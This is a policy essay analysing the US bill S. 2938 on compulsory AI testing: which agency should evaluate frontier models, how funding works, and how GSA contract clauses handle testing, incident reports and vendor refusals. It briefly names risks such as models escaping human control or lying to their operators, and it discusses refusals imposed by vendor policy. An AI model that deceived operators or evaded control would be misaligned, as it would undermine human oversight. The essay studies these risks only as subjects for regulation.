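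The program must help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the program must also develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

Nationalization would mean government ownership of AI companies or their systems. The bill would only let the Department propose it. Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out, and the government would normally have to compensate the owners. The clause is still significant because it would have a federal department prepare for a takeover of private laboratories.

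The bill's definition of superintelligence is easier to meet than the word suggests. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods, "match or exceed" human performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Many writers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, but under this bill a system that equaled people at most tasks could qualify. The bill also doesn't specify who decides when superintelligence seems likely, or whether the Department should start drafting options before then. Starting early would be wise, since a plan begun during an emergency is of little use.

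### Gathering evidence before regulating

The bill's stated purpose is to ensure that Congress bases its regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". The argument is based on the assumptions that Congress doesn't yet know enough to regulate well, would learn what it needs from compulsory tests, and has time to wait for the results.

Congress knows too little about some AI risks, but by December 2026 it had plenty of evidence that models can hack. Experts disagreed about how dangerous that is in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, even though Anthropic had treated its own model as exceptionally dangerous. Evidence about loss of control is thinner. Congress can still require companies to report serious incidents, as the June House draft would, before it settles either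 question, and those reports would provide more evidence.

Congress would learn a lot about hacking from compulsory tests, much less about scheming and almost nothing about jobs. The tests also wouldn't show whether licensing works better than audits or legal liability. To judge that, Congress would need evidence about how companies respond to rules, which a test of a model can't provide.

Waiting looks risky because AI hacking ability is growing quickly. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold in the 360 days before the first plan arrived, and those two models beat the trend. The program would provide some early warning in the meantime, which is a decent reason to start the tests immediately but a poor reason to postpone every other rule until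 they are finished.

Critics can also object that the Secretary "shall" recommend licensing requirements in the plan, even if the tests find little danger. This lends some support to Coyle's prediction that the program would grow into active regulation. A defender could reply that the recommendations must be "evidence-based" and match the risks, so the Secretary could propose very light licensing, and Congress could reject it. That is true, but the Secretary would still have to propose some form of licensing before anyone had established that it was needed.

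The ATOMIC Act, a House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California), seems to avoid this problem. It would create a narrower Energy Department program to test AI for nuclear risks. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the Department would report on trends, capabilities and risks within a year and update the report annually for seven years. Hawley and Blumenthal could keep their broader tests and ask the Secretary to assess whether licensing is justified, and what it would cost, before recommending it.

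## Why the Energy Department, and what the alternatives are

S. 2938 would put the testing program in the Energy Department, but the bill doesn't explain the choice. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, was already testing models when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, and they could have made that testing mandatory instead. The best argument for the Energy Department is that its laboratories have people and computers that CAISI has to borrow.

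### What an evaluating agency needs

Some tests use classified knowledge, so an evaluating agency needs staff with security clearances. It also needs experts on each kind of harm it tests for, and computers that can run a very large model without exposing its weights to theft. It needs legal authority to demand a model from a developer that refuses to cooperate. Finally, it needs steady funding and enough independence to report a finding that embarrasses a company or the president.

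| Need | Energy Department | CAISI | NSA | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Many | Few; borrows from other agencies | Many | None at first |
| Secure computing | Extensive | Limited; borrows | Extensive | None at first |
| Subject expertise | Excellent on nuclear weapons, good on biology, chemistry and power grids | Good on AI testing in general | Excellent on hacking, narrow otherwise | Depends on hiring |
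| Power to compel developers | Only if S. 2938 passes | None | None | Whatever Congress grants |
| Money | Large budget, but none for this program | About $11 million a year | Classified | None until Congress provides it |
| Independence | Doubtful, since it promotes and uses AI | Doubtful, since it promotes AI and has moved closer to the White House | Doubtful, since it uses hacking tools itself | Potentially the best |

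Legal authority shouldn't decide the matter, because Congress can give it to any agency. At present all three existing agencies depend on developers' consent.

### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in an earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Most of them work on other subjects, so far fewer could test a model at short notice. But contractors run almost all the laboratories, so the laboratories have more freedom over pay than a federal office has. They also have classified computers that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, uses to simulate weapons.

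Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the clearest case for the Department, because the NNSA can check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on such a test of Anthropic's Claude. In a memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) said it intended to lead evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, and to perform evaluations for chemical and biological threats, in classified and unclassified settings.

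The Department's position is weaker on biology than on nuclear threats. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page on its national security work, describes the NNSA as leading nuclear and radiological tests, but the Department as coordinating across the government on chemical and biological threats.

Some of the Department's other facilities would suit S. 2938 well. In July 2026 the Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial control equipment (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Evaluators could use it to study the infrastructure threats the bill covers. The Department can also run a leading company's models in a secure setting. According to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*,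 Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on a machine connected to a classified network.

However, about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, according to the 2024 bill's findings. Much of that access was presumably for open science, and the Department could keep model weights on classified networks. It would still have to keep the evaluation program well away from the laboratories' open research.

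### The Department as a promoter and customer of AI

Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models for research on the nuclear stockpile, including how plutonium ages, rather than to test the models themselves. This makes the Energy Department a customer of a company it would have to evaluate.

The Department also promotes AI. Its funding notice, *The Genesis Mission*, invites teams to speed up scientific research with new AI models. The president's 2027 budget request proposed a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department and $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a formal push for the national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. According to the paper, this work creates opportunities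 for defense research but also means greater harm if someone steals the results.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said AI companies should be "free to move fast" and develop partnerships with the laboratories, according to GovCIO's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Under S. 2938, Wright or a successor would decide which materials to demand from those companies and would sign the plan for regulating them.

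### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics argued that it was too lenient on safety because strict rules would slow the industry it was trying to build. By the early 1970s, some scientists at its own laboratories doubted its standards for emergency reactor cooling.

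The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, development and weapons. The latter became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The Department therefore descends from the promotional half of the commission, and S. 2938 would have it examine the products of the AI industry, which it is also trying to help.

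The comparison is imperfect because the commission decided whether a reactor could operate, while the Department wouldn't decide whether a model could be sold. A biased evaluator could still understate a model's danger in its report, or write a plan for permanent oversight that suited the Department's partners. Few outsiders could check the report, because the tests would be classified. If Congress later adopted licensing and put the Department in charge of it, the comparison would be very close.

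The Department also has less at stake in AI than the commission had in nuclear power, because it would still have weapons, physics and the electricity grid to look after if AI companies slowed down. I expect this to reduce the conflict but not remove it, since an individual laboratory or office may depend on AI much more than the Department as a whole does.

Congress provided for both expertise and independence when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. The commission has its own technical staff and pays the national laboratories for research it can't do itself. An AI evaluator outside the Energy Department could do the same. But a president can still exert control over a separate agency, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the nuclear commissioners.

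### CAISI

CAISI's main advantage is experience, since it has already tested dozens of models and has working relationships with their developers. Its main weakness is size. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut the laboratory programs of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about 14 percent overall. NIST says it had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025.

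The requested increase would pay for a fairly basic office. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that a minimal version needs $26 million a year. It puts the cost of doing everything the administration asks of CAISI in its AI Action Plan at up to $84 million. IFP also says that senior researchers would need salaries above the ordinary federal maximum, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025.

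CAISI doesn't need to own every facility it uses. IFP expects it to develop nuclear, chemical and biological tests with the Energy or Homeland Security departments, and the Department of Energy lists ten of its laboratories among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI's predecessor chaired. This cooperation weakens the argument that testing has to move to the Energy Department. But CAISI has to wait for access to facilities it borrows. In the 2024 memorandum, the Department promised only its "best effort within existing processes" to meet Commerce's requests for computing.

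Moving the program to CAISI wouldn't answer the objection based on the Atomic Energy Commission either. NIST (2026) says CAISI supports "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy," and its other focus areas include helping American AI abroad. CAISI has a smaller promotional budget than the Energy Department, but a similar conflict between promoting AI and testing it.

CAISI has also had turnover in its leadership. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might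 alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

### The NSA

The NSA has cleared staff, secure computers and deep knowledge of hacking, and the June 2026 order already assigns it to benchmark models' cyber capabilities. Its budget and staff numbers are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people it could spare. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Rajeev Gupta of the cyber insurer Cowbell says it is unclear which agency would have the expertise and staff to keep pace with AI.

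S. 2938 covers more than hacking. The NSA would be an odd choice to study labor markets, and a worse one to judge whether AI erodes civil liberties, given its own history of surveillance. It would also have a conflict of interest when a model finds an unknown software flaw. A tester should want the flaw fixed, but the NSA breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence and may want to use it.

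Meanwhile, a presidential memo in June called for national security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Developers may also have commercial worries, since a company with European customers might not want to tell them that the NSA has a copy of its weights.

### A new body

A new agency could work only on evaluation, with no AI program to promote and no other use for the models. But it would start with no staff, clearances or secure computers. The bill's 90-day deadline is hardly long enough for an existing department and plainly too short for a new agency. The AI Safety Board in Warner's September bill would avoid some of these problems by sitting inside the Commerce Department, but it would be less independent than a separate agency.

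The sponsors may see the Energy Department as a temporary choice, since the plan for permanent oversight can propose a new agency. But the Energy Secretary writes that plan, and would have to decide whether to recommend that the department give up the program.

Gupta suggests an alternative modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies would contribute money, staff and technical resources, and the government would supply regulatory authority. This would solve the problem of pay, because the companies already employ many of the best evaluators, but it would also make the evaluators dependent on the companies they examine. Hawley would probably reject this arrangement, since he opposes letting the companies write their own rules.

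### Money and committees

Congress usually authorizes spending on a new program in one law, often up to a stated amount, and provides the money in a later appropriations act. S. 2938 does neither, but it would not prevent Congress from funding the program later.

The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, looks far more generous. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, puts its authorization at $2.4 billion a year for five years. Most of that was for building and using AI. It would have paid for training data, computing, new researchers and at least eight research centers, each with a minimum of $30 million a year, which is more than all of CAISI would get under the 2027 request.

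Risk evaluation was one part of the program, and the bill reserved no share of the money for it. The Secretary would have had to classify risks such as help with nuclear weapons, malware, deception of human operators and autonomous action against human intentions. The bill didn't require any developer to submit a model. It also put evaluation inside the program that promoted AI, an arrangement closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's than S. 2938's is.

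In November 2024, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee reported a version of the bill that kept the risk program but dropped the $2.4 billion authorization. The bill then expired at the end of that Congress. The $2.4 billion figure is therefore not a measure of what Congress was ready to spend on testing AI.

The Energy Department could in theory fund a modest program from its existing budget. AnnDyl Policy Group's *Senate Appropriations Energy & Water Subcommittee FY2026 Bill and Report Released* (2025) reports a Senate proposal of $49.574 billion for the whole Department, and IFP's figure of $84 million for a well-equipped CAISI would be less than 0.2 percent of that. But appropriations acts tie money to particular purposes, so a Secretary can't freely move it. The evaluators would have to rely on existing AI and security budgets, where each test would compete for money with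 work that Congress had chosen to fund.

Committee jurisdiction also complicates the choice of the Energy Department. The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which handled the 2024 bill, oversees the Energy Department. Commerce Committee members would be giving a large new power to a department that another committee oversees, even though CAISI, which they oversee, already does similar work.

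Congress could move the program to Commerce with an amendment of a few words, because the Senate text defines "Secretary" only once, as the Secretary of Energy. Keeping the work at Commerce has some support in the House. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte to put Commerce's CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

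### Who decides where testing happens

If S. 2938 passed, the program would stay in the Energy Department until it expired or Congress changed the law. With a contract condition instead, an agency that wants to buy only tested models has to test them itself or accept someone else's results. The Pentagon might use the NSA, while a small civilian agency would probably turn to CAISI.

IFP notes that agencies can buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one part of the government pay another for work. The payments could give CAISI some income, though IFP regards them as a stopgap. Without a common tester, Larch might face a different evaluation for each of three customers, or look for the agency with the easiest one.

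Unless Congress writes the arrangement into law, the executive branch can also move the task whenever it likes. Neither CAISI's creation nor its later changes required a vote in Congress, for example. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and a mission centered on innovation, as the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* explains. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and the three senior staff due to move to the White House would report to them, according to CNA.

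That flexibility has some value. If the NSA turned out to be better than CAISI at testing models' hacking abilities, a president could reassign the work in a day, whereas a statute could leave it with the wrong agency for years. CAISI's adaptability may also have helped it survive the change from President Biden to President Trump. If a law had confined the office to safety, it might have lost its staff even while keeping its name.

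Creating the program by statute protects it less than it seems to. S. 2938 places the program in the Energy Department but doesn't specify an office, so the Secretary could put it in the NNSA, close to the people who test models for nuclear risks, or in the proposed office for promoting AI. Departments also reorganize themselves without new legislation, as the Energy Department did in November 2025 (Latitude Media's *Senate appropriators take a scalpel to DOE's 2026 budget*). The bill doesn't set a minimum staff or protect the program's head from dismissal.

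A Secretary who dislikes the program could give it two employees, ask Larch to fill in a form, run one easy test and send Congress a thin plan each year. Congress could complain that the tests fell short of the bill's standards, but anyone else would struggle to force the Secretary to do better. Larch would still have complied with the law and could release its model.

The statute would still have an important advantage because Larch's duty would remain in force, and the next Secretary could ask for the weights on their first day without waiting for Congress. If a hostile president canceled a contract condition that rested only on executive policy, the next administration would have to write a new one and put it into new contracts. Congress could make a contract condition more durable by enacting it, but companies that don't sell to the government could still avoid it.

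Durability also carries a risk, because a later administration could inherit the compulsory power and misuse it. A Secretary could make burdensome requests of a company that had criticized the president and leave its competitors alone. Congress would need to limit these requests as well as protect the evaluators.

A statute is therefore better at surviving a hostile administration, but S. 2938 would do little to stop an indifferent one from letting the program fade for lack of money. Congress could guard against this by authorizing and appropriating separate money for evaluation, placing the program apart from offices that promote AI, and having evaluators report their findings directly to Congress. The Energy Department would be a reasonable place for the program if Congress made those changes. Otherwise, whether the tests are funded matters more than whether Energy or Commerce runs them.

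## Testing as a condition of federal contracts

The government can require tests of the AI models it buys without S. 2938, by making testing a condition of winning or keeping federal contracts. By December 2026, it had used contract conditions to influence AI models' outputs and how vendors handle federal data, but it does not appear to have used them to make frontier developers submit models to CAISI.

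### How the government makes a condition

Congress can set contract conditions by statute, and it often does so in the defense bill because that bill passes every year. Section 889 of the 2019 defense act shows how broad such a condition can be. It barred agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, and from contracting with any company that used such equipment, even if it used the equipment only for work unrelated to the government. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) describes forthcoming requirements under section 1513 of the 2026 act, an AI provision, that cover source code, model weights and training methods. These appear to concern the security of AI systems rather than testing what a model can do.

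Without new legislation, the executive branch can amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs purchases by almost all executive agencies. An amendment can reach many contracts, but the process is slow, partly because the law normally requires a 60-day comment period for purchasing rules that significantly affect parties outside the government.

An agency can also write a clause for its own contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) matters most here because other agencies, and many state and local governments, buy through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA can introduce a clause quickly through a "class deviation", a memo in which it tells its staff to follow new text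 instead of the published regulation.

GSA can then add the clause to existing Schedule contracts through a "mass modification", which companies have a limited time to accept. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that contracting officers may grant exceptions but often refuse to. GSA has threatened to stop companies from receiving new orders until they accepted modifications, including one that imposed a vaccine mandate.

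Finally, an official can put a condition into a single contract. If the Treasury wanted to buy the model that Larch built to find flaws in banking software, it could ask every bidder for a CAISI report. The condition would bind only companies seeking that contract. Venable adds that, for commercial products, the official would need a waiver to include terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice.

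### What the government has adopted

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or regulation appears to make government testing for dangerous capabilities a condition of selling frontier models to agencies. The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary access, and the main testing bills would impose duties on developers directly. IFP notes that agencies can pay CAISI for evaluations, which would be a way to carry out such a condition, but no one is required to adopt one.

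Federal contracts already carry a condition on how models behave. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). According to Baker Botts, the White House budget office has called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". A company can therefore lose federal sales over its model's perceived ideology, but no equivalent rule covers the model's ability to hack or deceive.

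A budget office memo of April 2025 also requires pre-deployment testing, but there the phrase means testing a particular use of AI before an agency adopts it. The requirement applies to "high-impact" uses, those that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop any such use that didn't meet minimum practices by 3 April 2026 (Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts*). An agency that wants a chatbot to sort benefit claims might test whether it treats applicants fairly. It would have no reason to test whether the same model could break into a bank's computer systems, and the public might already have been using the model for months.

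### The GSA draft of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft of clause 552.239-7001 for its AI contracts. The draft let the government run automated tests of a vendor's system "at any time using its own benchmarks", covering bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose. The vendor had to supply the tools for running the tests, but the government did not have to share the benchmarks or the results. If the government found a problem, it could suspend use of the system until the vendor fixed it. Baker Botts objected that a vendor had no way to see the results or challenge the method before a suspension. S. 2938 would classify its tests, but it would give the developer a report.

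These tests would suit a customer better than an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities. They covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with any safeguards that version had, whereas evaluators often want the safeguards switched off. They also took place after the purchase, so the Treasury might find an alarming hacking ability in Larch's model a year after Larch began selling it to banks.

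The draft came closest to providing early government access when a vendor replaced a model that an agency already used. The vendor had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to the new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. But the draft did not stop the vendor from selling the new model to everyone else in the meantime.

Vendors also had to report any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until they resolved it, and keep logs for at least 90 days. The draft uses the definition of an incident in a federal information security law, although Baker Botts complained that the draft didn't define a reportable incident. That definition covers threats to information and computer systems, as well as violations of security policies. It would probably cover a model breaking into another company's network, but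 it might not cover a model lying to its operators without compromising any system, which S. 2938 would count as scheming.

The draft also reached companies without a federal contract. It made each contractor responsible for any "service provider" that directly or indirectly supplied, ran or licensed the AI system. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) predicted that contractors would write many of the clause's terms into their supplier agreements, a practice called flow-down. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its underlying model through a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate, but it would still be responsible for the developer's compliance.

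The most disputed terms concerned vendors' own safeguards. The government would receive a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft stated that the ban on refusals did not require retraining a model or changing its weights. Baker Botts therefore reads the ban as aimed at the safeguards around a model, such as filters, restrictions on use and system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a user's request). Venable notes that Anthropic had objected to a similar "lawful purpose" condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

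Suppose Larch blocks requests for working attacks on payment systems, and the Treasury wants such attacks to test its own defenses. Under the draft, Larch could not have kept the block solely because of company policy. The Treasury has a good reason, and officials could fairly argue that a software vendor shouldn't decide which lawful work they may do. But the rule would also have applied when Larch believed its model was too unreliable for a task. Baker Botts points out that many refusals exist for this reason, so removing them could make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful answers.

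The draft also required vendors to tell the government within seven days about any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, although it also let the government set some of them aside. An administration can use its buying power to demand dangerous-capability tests, but a later one could use the same power to weaken safeguards. S. 2938 is safer in this respect because it gives the Energy Secretary no authority to make a developer change its model, even to improve it.

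### The clause now in force

GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed adding the clause to Schedule contracts (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). It published a second draft in June. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, welcomed several of the changes but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation. It took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA scheduled an update for 6 November to add the clause to the Schedule program, the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described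 the update as planned. The clause is binding where contracts include it, but GSA says formal rulemaking will follow, so the text may change again.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe a much narrower clause than the one GSA proposed in March.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
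|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | GSA contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | The government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| 72-hour incident reports | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Incidents that affect the contract's model and may affect government data |
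| Outside AI providers | Contractor answers for all of them | Terms flow down to subcontractors that handle government data; contractor remains responsible |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractor must maximize use of American systems |
| Ideology | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; tests for "unsolicited ideological content" remain |

The change to incident reporting would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The March wording might have required OpenAI, which was already selling to the government through GSA, to report a suspected incident within 72 hours of the internal alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The final clause probably would not have required it to report even the break-in, unless government data was at risk.

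Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions the ban on refusals in its summary of the final clause, though that doesn't prove GSA removed it. The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Vendors must still report changes that materially weaken guardrails.

The government could use its testing right to support very different policies. The word "safety" would let an agency ask CAISI for hacking tests. But the government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase might become a euphemism for refusing to work with companies over content that officials dislike. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter final text left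 less room for political misuse than the first draft.

### Economy and efficiency

A president who wants to impose a testing condition without a new law would probably rely on the Procurement Act of 1949. It allows the president to set purchasing policies that give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The court found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and cheaper procurement.

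Courts examined that link in challenges to President Biden's 2021 order that agencies require contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19. The administration argued that vaccination would reduce sick leave and so make federal contracts cheaper and more reliable. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits largely upheld lower-court orders blocking the mandate. The Eleventh Circuit contrasted a requirement for entire workforces with the project-specific terms that Congress normally puts in procurement law.

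A Ninth Circuit panel accepted the administration's argument, but that court vacated the decision after Biden withdrew the mandate in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. Appeals courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, so whether a testing condition was upheld could depend on where a company sued.

Baker Botts thinks this history could threaten the most aggressive parts of GSA's March draft, which relied on the Procurement Act rather than specific authorization from Congress. It notes that three circuits have applied the major questions doctrine to presidential procurement orders. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance.

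A requirement to test the model that Larch sells to the Treasury would be fairly easy to defend, because the government would pay for the damage if the model leaked data or sabotaged the Treasury's code. A requirement to test every model that Larch builds, including those it sells only to banks, would look more like the vaccine mandate because it would use contracts to pursue a wider public goal.

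The timing of the tests could cause a similar problem. The Treasury needs results before it uses Larch's model, but it doesn't obviously need them before the banks use it. A lawyer could argue that attackers might use the public version against federal networks, so earlier testing saves the government money. The argument is plausible, but it would also justify many other conditions, which is what worried the courts about the vaccine mandate.

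Congress could largely avoid the dispute by enacting the condition itself. Section 889 applied to contractors' own use of Huawei equipment, so a similar provision could require any company that wants federal contracts to submit all its frontier models for testing. The Constitution would still limit what Congress could demand.

### Speech outside the contract

The First Amendment limits the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding. A 2003 law paid for programs against HIV and AIDS, but only if the organizations receiving the money had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this requirement violated the First Amendment rights of the American groups that had sued. Congress could choose which activities to fund, but it could not use the money to regulate speech "outside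 the contours of the program itself".

For AI, the decision suggests a distinction between the product the government buys and the rest of the vendor's business. The Treasury can insist on accurate, neutral answers from the model its own staff use. It would have a much weaker legal case for making Larch remove a political viewpoint from the version sold to banks, although courts have not settled whether a model's outputs count as its developer's speech. Larch could more easily win a challenge to a condition that stopped it from publishing its own safety research.

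The decision is less useful for challenging a testing requirement. Handing over model weights is not obviously speech, and a report on what a model can do doesn't commit Larch to any belief. The decision would help foreign developers even less, because when the same dispute returned in 2020, the Court held that the American groups' foreign affiliates operating abroad had no First Amendment rights.

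A contract condition is also easier to defend than S. 2938 against the claim that compulsory disclosure takes trade secrets without compensation, because Larch would have agreed to disclose them in return for business that the government didn't have to give it.

### Which developers each approach reaches

The table assumes that each developer has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the bill's compute threshold isn't the deciding factor. The last column describes the broader condition Congress could enact.

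| Developer | S. 2938 | Condition on models the government buys | Condition on all of a contractor's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor to government | Covered | Covered for those models | Covered |
| Frontier firm with no federal sales | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign open-weight laboratory | Covered if it sells to Americans, but hard to enforce | Model covered only if a contractor sells a product built on it | Laboratory not covered |
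| Startup reached only through a cloud reseller | Covered | Model covered; startup bound only if the reseller passes terms on | Startup probably not covered, because the reseller is the contractor |
| Vendor offering government a separate model | Both models covered | Government model only | Both models covered |

The most serious gap is that contract conditions don't reach a frontier firm with no federal sales, which may have the most dangerous model in the country. Demanding terms could also create more such firms. Baker Botts warned that the March terms might make federal sales unprofitable for companies that get only a small part of their revenue from them. The leading developers might then stop selling to the government, and agencies would buy from less capable vendors.

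A contract condition can change which models American contractors use without changing what a foreign laboratory does. Under the final GSA clause, for example, contractors don't have to pass the terms on foreign control down to "fully open" models, which publish their training code and data as well as their weights. This exemption doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. A contractor might therefore avoid building on Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot could carry on as before.

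A testing condition would work in a similar way, with the advantage that a contractor could give CAISI a copy of K3 without Moonshot's help once the weights were public. But CAISI could test the model only after its release.

The startup's obligations depend on who handles the data. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that agencies can buy Claude directly, through resellers or on major cloud platforms. A small developer might sell only through cloud platforms. If the cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the startup never sees government data, the GSA clause probably doesn't flow down to the startup. The government could still run its benchmarks on the model the cloud company provides.

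The cloud company would find it harder to answer questions about how the startup trained the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may depend on their providers for information about incidents and changes to a model. Contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even when they don't control the model. A testing condition would therefore have to require the reseller to obtain the startup's cooperation in advance, including access to a version with reduced safeguards if evaluators wanted one.

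A vendor with two models could comply fully and still defeat the purpose of testing. Suppose Larch trains a version for the Treasury that is poor at writing attacks, and keeps selling the original to banks. CAISI would test the weaker model and find little cause for concern. Some vendors do sell separate government products, such as Claude for Government, though these don't necessarily run on separate models. An agency could prevent this by requiring tests of the most capable model that a vendor sells to anyone, but that would again raise the legal questions about conditions that extend beyond the purchase.

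### Whether contract terms spread to commercial products

Supporters of contract conditions can argue that these gaps matter less than they seem, because companies will extend the government's terms to all their customers. There is some precedent. In 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power. The power-saving feature was cheap and lowered customers' electricity bills, so manufacturers had little reason to build a separate line without it, and it became common in ordinary computers.

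Whether AI vendors would do the same depends on which part of the product a condition affects. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so a developer would prefer to sell the same weights to all its customers. A condition that required changes to the weights would probably change the commercial product too. Filters, logs and storage are much easier to vary between customers.

Most of GSA's final clause covers parts of an AI service that vendors can easily vary between customers. Vendors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and reserve certain custom developments for the government. These terms encourage vendors to run a separate service for the government. Even the March draft's ban on refusals would not have required changes to a model's weights, so Larch could have turned off its filters for the Treasury and kept them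 on for banks.

The industry's response to the drafts also suggests that vendors did not plan to adopt the terms for all their customers. Mondaq reports that vendors complained that GSA was departing from commercial practice, and the final clause applies to fewer products than the drafts did. The clause has been in force only since October, so it is too early to know whether any of its terms will spread beyond federal contracts.

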